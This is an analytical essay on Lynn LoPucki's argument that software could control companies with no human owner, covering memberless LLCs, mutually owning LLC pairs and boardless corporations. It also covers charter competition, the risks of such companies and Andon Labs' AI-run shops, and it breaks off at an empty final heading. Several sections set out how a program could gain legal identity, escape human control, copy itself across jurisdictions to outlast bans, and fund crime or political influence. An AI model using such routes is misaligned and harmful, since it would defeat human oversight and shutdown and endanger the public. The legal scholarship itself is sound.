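# Lynn LoPucki on companies controlled by AI

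## Who Lynn LoPucki is and the theory of company law behind his argument

Lynn M. LoPucki is an American scholar of bankruptcy and company law. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, he argued that existing law lets a computer program control a company that has no human owner or manager, and that such companies would make artificial intelligence much more dangerous. He also argued that governments would find it nearly impossible to stop these companies, because governments compete to sell company registrations and any government that tightened its rules would lose customers to the others.

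LoPucki had been writing about this kind of competition, and about how businesses escape legal control, for about twenty years before he applied either idea to AI.

### LoPucki's career and earlier work

LoPucki practised bankruptcy and commercial law in Gainesville, Florida, from 1972 to 1980 and then became a full-time academic. According to his curriculum vitae (2026), he taught at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 1999 to 2022, and he held a chair there when he wrote "Algorithmic Entities". He moved to the University of Florida in August 2022 and remains a professor emeritus at UCLA. According to the University of Florida Levin College of Law's profile, *Lynn LoPucki*, the bankruptcy research database that carries his name collected data on the bankruptcies of large public companies from 1994 to 2022 and supplied them to researchers around the world.

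His best-known early article, *The Death of Liability* (1996), concerns companies that cannot be made to pay. If a court orders a business to pay money but the business owns nothing that the winner can seize, the order is worthless, and lawyers call the business "judgment proof". LoPucki described four ways to become judgment proof. A business can pledge its assets to a lender who collects before anyone else. It can keep its assets in one company and run its risks through another. It can also hold wealth in forms that the law protects from seizure, or move it abroad. None of these methods was new in 1996, but LoPucki thought that computers had made the necessary record-keeping cheap and that competition would push more and more firms to use them. He predicted that liability for accidents and breaches of statute would disappear. He expected contract debts to remain enforceable, since a bank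 can refuse to lend until the owners give personal guarantees.

Other scholars doubted that this was happening. Schwarcz disputed the thesis in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* and reported that another critic, James J. White, had found no evidence in the data that judgment proofing was increasing. Thirty years later, American companies still pay large judgments, so the prediction was at the very least premature. This matters for LoPucki's argument about AI because it has a similar structure. He identifies something the law does not prevent, shows that it is getting cheaper, and expects people to do it. He can be right about the law even if few people ever do it.

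The database led to a second line of work. Large American companies can often choose where to file for bankruptcy, and in his 2005 book *Courting Failure*, LoPucki argued that courts were competing for these cases and that the competition was corrupting the courts. Delaware's bankruptcy court was a leading destination for such cases, and Joseph Biden, then a senator for the state, attacked the research. LoPucki replied in the *Legal Times*. "Corporate Charter Competition", which appeared in the *Minnesota Law Review* in the same year as "Algorithmic Entities", applies his reasoning to governments that compete to attract companies.

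### What counts as an algorithmic entity

A legal person, or entity, is anyone or anything that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings, corporations, partnerships and government agencies are legal persons, but ships, animals, trees and software are not. The law treats a program as property, so whatever a trading program earns belongs to the person or company that owns it, and the program cannot make a contract on its own behalf.

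A government creates a company by granting it a charter, for which it collects fees and usually an annual tax. The limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible American form of company. Its owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts personally, and they set most of its rules by private agreement. That freedom to set the rules led the law professor Shawn Bayern to propose an LLC with no members, governed by software. LoPucki starts from Bayern's work.

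LoPucki calls an entity "algorithmic" if an algorithm controls it, meaning that the software makes the entity's decisions without human participation and the software's creator can no longer modify it. He confines the article to entities that control themselves, rather than those that owners or members control. A charity with no members can be autonomous in this sense, but it is not algorithmic while a human board makes its decisions.

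These conditions exclude most of what people now call AI-run businesses. If an entrepreneur lets an AI agent handle a shop's pricing, purchasing and customer service but can still retrain the agent or close the shop, the shop is an ordinary company. LoPucki is writing about companies whose founders have permanently given up control. Evidence that AI can run a business therefore supports only part of his argument, which also requires someone willing to give up control and a legal form that permits it.

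Such an arrangement gives the software a legal identity. It can exercise the company's rights to hold money, sign contracts and hire people, and those who deal with the company may have no way to tell that no human controls it.

### The competition to sell charters

LoPucki's theory of why governments will not prevent this rests on three features of company law. A company can register anywhere, regardless of where it operates. Once registered, it can do business almost anywhere else. The company law of the place where it is registered still governs it wherever it does business.

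American lawyers know the last of these as the internal affairs doctrine. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces its dominance in the United States back to at least the 1860s. The doctrine makes a market in charters possible. If one state requires every company to give its workers seats on the board, a company that dislikes the rule can register in another state and keep its factory, offices and customers where they are. The first state then loses the registration fee without changing how the company is run.

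The rule is less universal than LoPucki's summary suggests. Open Casebook's *Choice of Law* points out that many countries outside the United States apply the company law of the country where a company has its headquarters, and the competition could not work under that approach. For Europe, LoPucki cites *Centros*, a 1999 judgment in which the European Union's Court of Justice required Denmark to admit a company registered in Britain even though it planned to do all its business in Denmark. His description fits the United States best, the European Union fairly well, and countries that look to the headquarters less well.

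Scholars have long argued over whether this market produces a race to the top, towards laws that make companies more valuable, or a race to the bottom, towards laws that let managers exploit shareholders. LoPucki rejects both descriptions in *Corporate Charter Competition* (2018). He argues that companies choose the states that regulate them least, and states trim their rules to attract them, until no meaningful regulation is left. In the process, states hand over the power to decide how managers and shareholders will divide control, and managers then use it. He adds that voters cannot reverse the process, because neither a state's citizens nor Congress could impose serious rules on companies without first ending the competition, which he considers nearly impossible politically.

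"No meaningful regulation" needs a qualification. Tax, criminal and environmental law apply to a company because of what it does and where, and a new charter does not exempt it. LoPucki's conclusion concerns the law that creates companies and determines who may control them. His evidence is also limited to public companies. In a 2017 summary of *Corporate Charter Competition*, he explained that he studied only these because the competition is strongest there and nearly all the empirical research covers them. An algorithmic entity would more likely be a small private LLC, so "Algorithmic Entities" extends the theory to a part of the market that the earlier study did not examine.

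### What Delaware earns

Delaware, a state of about a million people, is the leading seller of charters in the United States. According to LoPucki, company taxes and filing fees supplied 27 percent of its budget in 2004. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* shows $1,846.5 million in taxes on business entities and $171.4 million in fees for the 2025 fiscal year. DEFAC (2026), the state's panel of revenue forecasters, puts total receipts of the General Fund, the main operating account, at $6,694.3 million, which makes the current share about 30 percent. Journalists' figures vary. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* says the share is usually 25 to 30 percent, while *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) puts it at more than a third.

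LLCs and partnerships make up about 80 percent of the 2.29 million entities on Delaware's register, but DEFAC's revenue worksheet shows that they paid only $522.1 million of the tax, or roughly $285 each. Corporations paid about $3,100 each on average. This difference matters for LoPucki's argument because a stricter rule for LLCs alone would put at risk revenue worth about 8 percent of the General Fund. That is still a lot of money for a small state and a reason to resist such a rule, but a much weaker one than the 30 percent figure suggests.

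Recent events support LoPucki's view that a state will adjust its law to keep companies registered there. After a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package, Tesla moved its registration to Texas. Delaware's legislature soon responded with what *State Competition*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, calls the most sweeping amendments to the state's corporate law in fifty years. The amendments protect certain transactions from challenge if the company has followed set approval procedures, and they make it easier for companies to resist shareholders' demands for internal records. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that Delaware's Secretary of State later credited the new law and marketing with calming companies' unease about the state.

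LoPucki's forecast for Delaware has been less accurate. He wrote in 2017 that the state's dominance was at high risk because companies were moving shareholder disputes from the courts to private arbitration, and its expert courts were its main attraction. In 2025 Delaware chartered 334,461 new entities, over 15 percent more than the year before, and it remained the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500. LoPucki had allowed for this by saying that the competition would continue whatever happened to Delaware.

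### Romano's defence of the competition

Most academics who study the competition think well of it. The best-known phrase for their view comes from a 1993 book by Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, who called the competition the "genius of American corporate law". She argued that states pay attention to what investors want because they want the revenue from charters. Investors will pay less for shares in a company if the law where it is registered lets managers cheat them, so managers have a reason to register where the law is good. Competing states also update their codes quickly when markets change, and companies with different needs can find codes that suit them. Romano also saw a merit in Delaware's small size, because a state that depends on charter fees has a strong reason to stay responsive, whereas a national government would hardly notice losing them.

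LoPucki agrees with much of this as description. He and Romano both think that Delaware's dependence on fees makes it serve the companies that pay them, but they disagree about who else is affected. Romano treats a company as a kind of contract that people enter voluntarily, so a shareholder who dislikes Delaware law can buy something else. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar put the point more bluntly in 2002, writing that a company's legal home affects only how directors and shareholders settle their disputes.

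LoPucki replies that the law of the place of registration also decides who can control a company, what the government and the public can find out about it, and how well the police can investigate it. The victims of a fraud run through an anonymous company never agreed to that company's rules. His argument is the stronger one on this point, because share prices can show whether investors gain from the competition but are a poor guide to losses that fall on strangers. Scholars have done little to measure those losses. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026), in the law review that published "Algorithmic Entities", says there is "virtually no scholarship" on how the choice of a place of incorporation helps or hinders corporate lawbreaking. LoPucki, too, therefore has little systematic evidence of how large the harm is.

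### Later statements on AI

LoPucki took the argument to practising lawyers in April 2018 with *Algorithmic entities* (LoPucki, 2018), an article in the *Daily Journal*, a California legal newspaper. He wrote that the consensus among legal scholars was that anyone with the means could put an algorithm in control of a corporation, partnership or LLC without breaking any law. "Consensus" was too strong, since his own law review article had called Bayern's claim about memberless LLCs "questionable" and cited the objections of the lawyer Matthew Scherer.

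His list of publications, which he revised in June 2026, has no later title on algorithmic entities. He has since written mostly about bankruptcy courts, corporate greenhouse gas emissions and the duties of companies to people other than shareholders. *Against Limited Liability* (2026), a post on a Harvard Law School forum about a forthcoming article, does mention AI. In it he writes that wealthy owners will place technologies such as AI, virus laboratories and cyber-warfare in companies with almost no assets, so that nobody pays when something goes wrong. He also writes that states adopted limited liability to attract businesses or to avoid losing them.

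LoPucki now proposes a federal statute that would make those who control a company pay for the injuries it causes. He was less hopeful in 1996, when he doubted that even abolishing limited liability for shareholders would save the liability system. But the remedy requires a controller who has money and whom a court can reach, and the post does not address companies with no human controller.

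## How software could control a company that no human owns

LoPucki's account of how software could take control of a company begins with a proposal by Shawn Bayern, who teaches at Florida State University and first trained in computer science. Bayern's version depends on a disputed reading of American LLC law. LoPucki replaced it with a safer version, then argued that software could take control of most kinds of company in most countries.

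### Bayern's memberless LLC

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, described how a program could control money through Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks. Banks must verify who their customers are, which keeps a program from having its own account. Anyone who holds the right cryptographic key can spend Bitcoin, and a program can hold a key. Bayern imagined software that runs a network of vending machines, collects the payments, pays people to install and restock the machines, and checks that they have done the work. The software would have money to spend but no legal standing, so it could not own a building or sue a supplier.

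An LLC would fill the gap. Bayern's method has four steps, carried out by the person whom LoPucki calls the initiator:

1. The initiator forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that sets its internal rules, which commits it to act as a particular program directs.
3. The initiator transfers the computers and the rights in the software to the LLC.
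4. The initiator withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The program is still property, and the LLC now owns it. But the LLC is a legal person, and its operating agreement governs what it does. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2015) sets out the underlying principle that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to a program's output. Businesses already rely on this in small ways. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) gives the example of owners whose pay depends on a formula that software calculates and no human understands in detail. Bayern's method extends the practice from a single payment to every decision the company makes. If the program's output is an instruction to buy a building, the LLC buys it and holds the title, and the program's later output determines what happens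 to the building.

The program does not have to be intelligent; a simple program that brokers online storage space would do. But it needs a way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores one loses by default. Bayern suggests that the initiator could hire a lawyer in advance with authority only to defend the company.

The fourth step, in which the sole member leaves, is the controversial one. A member who stays can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take back control at any time, so the program is independent only if the member leaves. Whether an LLC can continue without a member depends on the wording of state statutes.

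### The dispute over companies without members

More than twenty states base their LLC law on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and Bayern noticed that the 90-day rule is not on the list. He concluded that an initiator could use the agreement to override the rule, though he acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. New York's statute gives a memberless LLC 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Bayern reads this as allowing the initiator to set a period of any length in the agreement.

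Matthew Scherer disputed both readings in a series of blog posts in 2017 and again in a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. As LoPucki summarises the posts, Scherer argued that an LLC can lack members only briefly under either statute. He argued that a company that has lost its last member no longer fits New York's definition of an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". He also took the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators expected human beings to have ultimate control. He thought a court would reject as absurd any reading that removed humans from control.

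Bayern (2019) answered these points in detail in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, and his argument about the wording is stronger. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute expressly provides for a period without members. The official comment on the uniform act describes the 90-day rule as a default, which the agreement can replace. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Even a dissolved company can still own property and bring lawsuits while it winds up, which can take years.

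Bayern's examples are less persuasive about what legislators intended. In 2014 he illustrated the memberless LLC with a family company whose last surviving parent dies, leaving the children thirty days to decide whether to become members. Several states also allow "shelf" companies, which someone forms in advance and keeps until a buyer wants one. In both cases someone is expected to become a member, and Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that governs itself. Legislators clearly foresaw gaps in membership, but they may not have foreseen a company that would never have another member. A judge who looked to the statutes' purpose would therefore have good reason to side with Scherer.

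LoPucki, who shared Scherer's doubts, turned instead to an alternative that Bayern had put in a footnote.

### Two companies that own each other

Alternatively, an initiator forms two LLCs, A and B, as the only member of each. Both adopt operating agreements that leave their decisions to the same program. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the initiator withdraws from both. Each LLC is then the other's only member. LoPucki calls this pair a "dyad".

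Each company is the other's member, so neither is memberless and the 90-day period never begins. LLC statutes allow one company to be a member of another, and businesses have long done this. If A agrees to sell a warehouse and the buyer's lawyer asks for the written consent of A's member, B supplies it. B's operating agreement commits it to follow the program, so the program that chose to sell the warehouse also produces the consent. The program likewise controls amendments to either company's operating agreement, because only the other company can agree to them. Someone tracing A's ownership would get to B and then back to A, without reaching a human being.

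Corporation statutes often bar companies from voting shares they hold in each other, because directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in office. Bayern found no similar rule in the typical LLC statute. LoPucki concludes that two LLCs that own each other are probably lawful under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all American states. Bayern reads even Scherer as accepting that determined founders could achieve this result in practice, and quotes his remark that he saw no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

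Having two companies own each other does not overcome Scherer's broader objection. A judge who believed that legislators meant humans to keep ultimate control of every LLC would have the same reason to reject this arrangement as to reject a single company with no members. But the judge would have less support in the text of the law, because the two companies satisfy the membership rules as written.

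### Corporations and partnerships

Bayern thought his method could not work for a corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki disagreed. Delaware's statute puts a corporation under the management of a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document the corporation files with the state. LoPucki and several other scholars read this exception as allowing a corporation to have no board.

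LoPucki tested this reading in 2016 by forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware. Under its certificate, BA 230 LLC manages the corporation in place of a board. Delaware granted the charter. When he filed the corporation's annual tax report for 2016, the online form did not require the name of a director, and the state accepted the payment. In August 2017 the state's website still showed the corporation in good standing.

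In the test, a registry accepted a corporation with no human director, but LoPucki does not report that any court ruled on the arrangement or that software ran either company. The result is also harder to interpret because Delaware law requires tax reports to name at least one director and requires directors to be human. LoPucki acknowledges that the statute does not specify how this applies to a corporation with no directors. Officials may have decided that these corporations are exempt, or the website may not have checked. If it did not check, the corporation's good standing is little evidence that the arrangement is lawful.

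LoPucki then designs a corporate version of the mutually owned pair. Two corporations, Parent and Subsidiary, each name the other as manager in their certificates. Subsidiary issues all its shares to Parent. Parent issues none, since Delaware law does not require a corporation to issue shares. Because Parent has no shareholders, it cannot do anything that requires their approval, so Subsidiary has to carry on the business.

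The weak point is the ownership of Parent. A few courts have held that the people who set up a corporation may own it even if it never issued shares. An initiator, or the initiator's creditors, might therefore claim the unissued shares and remove the program. LoPucki proposes having another company act as the initiator, give up any claim to Parent and then dissolve, so that nobody is left to make the claim.

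He also describes a version with circular shareholdings. Delaware does not let a subsidiary vote shares in its parent, but in 1987 the state's Supreme Court allowed a Delaware subsidiary to do so because the parent was registered in Panama, whose law governed the question. An initiator could do the same by registering the parent in a country that also allows this.

These structures are more complicated than a pair of LLCs and give a hostile court more to object to, so an initiator would have little reason to prefer them. They matter more for regulation, because if LoPucki is right about corporations, a state could not solve the problem by tightening its LLC law alone.

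Other American business forms are simpler. The Model Business Corporation Act, which more than half the states have adopted, lets shareholders agree to abolish the board. A sole shareholder can do this, and that shareholder can be another company. A partnership needs two partners, but both can be companies, and shell corporations commonly serve as partners in limited partnerships.

A program could also work through human directors. If it controls a company that owns most of a corporation's shares, it can have that company appoint directors and replace any who disobey. Directors have a legal duty to act in what they believe to be the corporation's best interests, but LoPucki says there is an established trade in "nominee directors", who do what the client tells them, and that two of them each held more than 4,000 directorships. He thinks a program would have more difficulty with companies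 whose shares trade on a stock exchange, because American law requires anyone who controls more than 5 percent of such a company's shares to disclose it. He concludes that a program could hide its control only by committing securities fraud.

### Companies outside the United States

LoPucki examined the law of eight jurisdictions to see how far the argument applies abroad. He chose them for variety in geography and in their approach to selling charters. In each, he looked at the most common types of company and reported on the one software could most easily control. The table lists the jurisdictions from most to least receptive.

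| Jurisdiction and type of company | Does the law forbid circular ownership? | Which posts must a human fill? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (United Arab Emirates) offshore company | Weakly | None |
| United Kingdom company | Yes | One director |
| Chinese LLC | No | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH (limited liability company) | No | One director |
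| Japanese LLC | No | One representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | One managing director |

All eight jurisdictions require members or shareholders, so Bayern's memberless LLC would not work in any of them. They also let companies be members or shareholders, so two companies could own each other except where the law forbids circular ownership. In those places, LoPucki suggests, an ownerless company from a more permissive jurisdiction could own the local one.

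Five of the eight require a company's corporate owners to act through a human representative. British companies need one human director, but LoPucki does not count Britain among the five because two corporate directors could outvote that person. He argues that in Japan, India and Germany the representative is only an agent, whom the owners can instruct and replace. India's designated partners, for example, file the company's documents and are liable for penalties if it breaks the rules on those documents. He makes exceptions for Switzerland, where managing directors have a duty of overall management that they cannot give up, and for China, where a supervisor serves a three-year term and can inspect the company's finances.

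The survey supports a narrower claim than LoPucki's conclusion that algorithmic entities "could exist almost anywhere in the world". In most of these places, the program would need at least one person willing to hold a post and follow instructions from an owner they might never meet. That person could refuse or go to the police, and in India would risk personal penalties. LoPucki recognises that such a nominee might disobey or expose the arrangement, but expects most to comply because they are easy to replace.

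Specialists have also disagreed with LoPucki about Germany. In 2017 Bayern, Burri and colleagues wrote in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that the sole member of a GmbH must be human, which would rule out the pair there. But the statute they quote refers only to "one person or several persons", and German parent companies routinely own GmbH subsidiaries, so LoPucki's reading looks correct.

The same article describes an older German debate that resembles the one between Bayern and Scherer. A GmbH can lose its only member by accident, for instance if the member dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about what happens next. Most now think that the company can exist without members for a transitional period but must then dissolve, partly because a company with no members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that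 this reason is much weaker if software can make those decisions.

### How a court might respond

In his 2019 essay, Bayern also asks how the question would ever come before a judge. He imagines a robot that controls an LLC and has it buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner. Bayern doubts that they would have any legal claim. He also doubts that a court would want to undo the sale, since the seller has received the full price and nobody has suffered a loss. By the time anyone objected to a busy online company, it might have completed millions of transactions.

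The example leaves out the most likely challenger, the state. Bayern accepts elsewhere in the essay that a state could seek to dissolve such a company, as it can any LLC. Dissolution would not have to reverse the sale of the house, because a company that is winding up can sell its property and pay its debts in the ordinary way. His argument gives good reason to think that private lawsuits would be rare and slow, but much weaker reason to think that a determined state would be powerless.

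LoPucki is more convincing on how hard it would be to distinguish LLCs that their members control from those they don't. Suppose an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a small sum to join. Its operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and 20 have promised in advance to vote against everything. The company has plenty of members, but none of them can change what the program does. A court that banned memberless LLCs would have to decide how much power members must have, and ordinary businesses also use agreements that make change difficult. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, but they rarely do.

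Such a company would not quite meet LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity, because its members could in theory still agree to change the software, though in practice this might make little difference. The example therefore supports LoPucki's argument in one respect, because it suggests that founders could put a company almost entirely beyond human control even if courts rejected both the memberless LLC and the mutually owned pair.

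Bayern's essay cites no decision on an LLC that software governs without human members. His best evidence that legislators would tolerate one is a Vermont statute that lets certain LLCs hand some or all of their governance to a blockchain, the kind of shared digital record that Bitcoin runs on. The statute supports governance by software but does not settle whether an LLC can do without members. Reyes (2021) returned to the subject in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, published in the *Washington Law Review*, and Bayern (2021) still maintained in a book chapter that the memberless LLC works under existing law.

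A single court ruling against these companies would not necessarily settle whether they can operate. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a New York ruling would bind only companies registered in New York, so an initiator could register in another state and still do business in New York. Bayern wrote in 2014 that one state's permission would be enough.

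## Why LoPucki thinks such companies would be dangerous

LoPucki argues that algorithmic entities would be dangerous because software gains a lawful identity by controlling a company, and because of what changes when no human controls that company. Bayern agrees that a company would give software new legal abilities, but he expects them to be useful and sees little extra danger in removing the humans.

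### What a company gives software

LoPucki acknowledges that software can do serious harm without controlling a company. For example, a program could encrypt people's files and collect ransoms in Bitcoin. But it would need an identity to use the money in the ordinary economy, even to order goods from Amazon.

LoPucki thinks companies would let criminal software move its money into legitimate business, as shell companies already do for human criminals. A program that pretended to be human would have to commit fraud, could be discovered at any time, and would deal with people who expect to meet the same person again. It could avoid these problems by using a company, because forming one is legal, businesses are used to dealing with companies, and nobody finds it odd when a different employee turns up to a meeting.

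American companies also have constitutional rights, including free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend money to influence elections. LoPucki argues that profitable algorithmic entities could use this right to oppose limits on AI. The Court assumed that the public would know who was spending the money, but donors have since hidden behind layers of companies, and a program could do the same.

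In his 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, Shawn Bayern deliberately sets political rights aside and deals only with basic legal abilities such as making contracts and owning property. In an interview about the book, *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* (2021), he points out that legal persons need not all have the same rights, since nobody thinks that corporations can marry. A court or legislature could therefore deny political rights to software-controlled companies. But Bayern's method uses an ordinary LLC, which would keep the same rights as any other LLC until someone changed the law, so LoPucki is right that the political rights would come with the company.

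### Who would launch one

An initiator gives up both ownership and control, so it is not obvious why anyone would do it. LoPucki suggests five motives:

- **Terrorism.** The initiator could program the company to pay for attacks or organise them.
- **Benefits.** The company could send its spare money to the initiator or to someone the initiator chose. It could also promote the initiator's products or harass opponents.
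- **Impact.** A donor who does not trust charities to follow instructions could leave money to a program instead. So could someone who wanted to control their descendants after death in ways the law does not permit.
- **Curiosity.** People have spent time and money on computer viruses that earned them nothing.
- **Avoiding liability.** An initiator could tell the program to maximise profit and leave it to work out how. If the program later ordered a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the initiator intended it, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness.

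LoPucki says that these motives "assure" that people will launch algorithmic entities once the technology is available. This claim is too strong for the second motive, because someone who wants money from a business can usually get it by owning the business, and an owner can correct the software when it makes mistakes. The desire to avoid liability is a better reason to give up control, though giving up control may not prevent liability everywhere. LoPucki notes that German law makes shareholders liable to the company for certain losses if they deliberately or very carelessly let it be run by someone who is not allowed to be a director.

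Charity may be the most likely motive, and Bayern also gives it as an example. He imagines a donor who wants software to award grants by fixed criteria because the donor worries more about corrupt or incompetent staff than about hackers. LoPucki and Bayern thus agree that some people would have harmless reasons to create these companies.

Eventually, such companies might form without a human motive. LoPucki quotes Bayern's remark that legal personhood is "like fire" because anyone who has it can pass it on, so a program that controls one company could form others. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* similarly predicts that the people who start autonomous organisations will stay hidden at first, and that AI systems with enough resources may later start such organisations themselves.

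### Why LoPucki expects crime to be the best market

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime because their advantage over human-controlled companies is greatest there. In a lawful business, a human owner can use the same software and get much the same results. In a criminal one, the human owner might go to prison, but the police cannot arrest a program, and the threat of death or capture does not deter it.

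LoPucki's most alarming example is a business that arranges murders, which he takes from an essay on companies that run themselves. An anonymous LLC would match killers with customers and launder its fees through other companies. But the killers and customers would still be human, so the police could arrest them and persuade them to talk.

LoPucki's reasoning also explains only where an algorithmic entity would have an advantage, not whether many people would create one for crime. A criminal who wants to get rich can use AI while keeping control of the business and its profits. Giving up control makes more sense for someone who wants to cause destruction, or who fears prison more than they want the money.

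### Bayern's willing collaborator

Bayern's main reply is that removing humans adds very little. LoPucki quotes him as saying that software can already do "quite a lot, legally" with one willing collaborator who is a legal person. Companies already own most AI software, and the people who run those companies can let it make as many decisions as they like. If they let it make all of them, the result looks just like an algorithmic entity. Bayern therefore saw "few systematic downsides" to allowing companies without members and favoured experimenting with them before regulating.

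The collaborator doesn't need to do much. Bayern wrote in a note to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that a robot could deal extensively with the legal system if an existing legal person consented, or even failed to object.

LoPucki argues that a company with no human collaborator would be more dangerous because it could be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy.

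LoPucki argues that software would be more ruthless than a human controller, because almost any human would refuse to do some things, while software would feel no sympathy unless someone had programmed it to. This argument holds when the software is compared with a human collaborator who pays attention. It is much weaker when the comparison is with the passive collaborator in Bayern's note, who may never ask what the software is doing. LoPucki acknowledges that a careful initiator could build limits into the program, but he worries about the least careful initiator, whose program would have the fewest limits.

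The argument about deterrence is stronger. If a company plans a crime, the government can threaten to imprison the person who controls it, and friends and colleagues can pressure that person too. Even a passive collaborator has something to lose and can switch the software off once the police arrive. An algorithmic entity has no person to threaten or pressure. LoPucki writes that a program planning a bombing would risk only the resources it spent on the plan.

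LoPucki goes too far when he says that nobody could deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, though he allows that someone might deter it from particular ways of pursuing them. Much of the law provides this second kind of deterrence. If a program's goal is to make money, the threat of losing its assets gives it a reason to do so lawfully. Such threats would do much less to stop a program whose goal was to hurt people.

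Copying is the weakest of the three differences. LoPucki says that a human who wants many companies must either recruit people to run them or run them all personally, which gives a court a reason to treat them as one business. But human criminals can already hire nominee directors, though software would make copying faster and cheaper. A court might also treat companies that run identical software as one business, a possibility LoPucki does not discuss.

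Deterrence is therefore the difference that holds up best against Bayern's reply. Bayern did not answer this point in his 2019 essay. He quoted LoPucki's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on the issue, called this reaction "honest horror", and left discussion of the overall benefits and dangers for another time. In his book, Bayern jokes that if malicious AI takes over the world, it is unlikely to do so by buying houses. The joke does not address LoPucki's concern about what a program could do with money and a legal identity once nobody could be punished for its decisions.

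### Copying a company into ten jurisdictions

These companies could be hard to eliminate because a program could form a new company and put a copy of itself in charge, although such copying does not require the absence of humans. LoPucki writes that forming a company can take as little as an hour and cost as little as seventy dollars. In his footnote, the speed and the price come from different states. Arizona charged $50 to form an LLC, while Delaware charged $1,000 for its one-hour service.

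If one government threatened to act, the program could set up a copy elsewhere and dissolve the original company. If a court seized one company's assets, the others could carry on. The copies could also cooperate without communicating, because each could examine its own code to predict what the others would do.

LoPucki illustrates the advantage with ten jurisdictions that are considering a ban on algorithmic entities, each with a 90 percent chance of adopting it. A program with a copy in every one, he says, "would expect to survive in one". That is correct as an average, since ten chances of 10 percent add up to one. It does not mean that a copy would always survive. If the governments decide independently, the chance that all ten adopt the ban is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one does not is therefore:

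1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

The chance rises quickly with the number of jurisdictions. It is just over 99 percent with 44, and LoPucki says hundreds of governments compete to sell charters.

These figures hold only if the governments decide independently. If they instead negotiate a treaty that has a 90 percent chance of success and takes effect either everywhere or nowhere, the chance that at least one copy survives falls to 10 percent, however many governments take part. The average number of surviving copies in the ten jurisdictions is still one, because all ten survive if the treaty fails.

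Charter competition could have the opposite effect. Each government that adopted the ban would leave more customers for those that did not, so the last few would have more reason to refuse. In the extreme case, exactly one government would always refuse, and a copy would be certain to survive. The example relies on LoPucki's theory of how governments behave, so it is not separate evidence for that theory. Survival in one place would also matter less if the other nine governments refused to let companies from there do business.

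### Whether software can support itself

An algorithmic entity needs money to pay for its computers, and LoPucki thought in 2018 that researchers might already have solved this problem. Programs could beat the best human players at chess and Go, and he reported that most commentators believed similarly sophisticated software could run a profitable business. He estimated that a program for a simple vending business could run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars. For a complex business, he considered a modified copy of IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. That copy might need a machine costing $500,000 to $1 million.

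AI's skill at games turned out to be poor evidence that it could run a shop. The most direct tests come from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. Its Project Vend experiment began with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two companies also put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. The agent there ordered stock and set prices to try to make a profit, but according to Vending Times (2026), people quickly manipulated it.

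In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), it also chose the products and set the prices. But it made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

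The company's café in Stockholm had similar problems. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. When staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

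These experiments show that AI can do much of a manager's work, including tasks such as hiring that LoPucki's examples barely required. They do not show that AI can support itself, because Andon Labs supplied the money and human staff could point out mistakes. They also provide little evidence of ruthlessness, since the mistakes were mostly clumsy. AI has improved quickly since the spring of 2026, so these failures are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

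An algorithmic entity might not need to make a profit. A wealthy donor could leave it enough money to run on investment income, and a terrorist might need it to last only a few months. Of LoPucki's claims, the prediction that these companies will grow rich and multiply depends most on their ability to support themselves.

### Whether any company of 2026 qualifies

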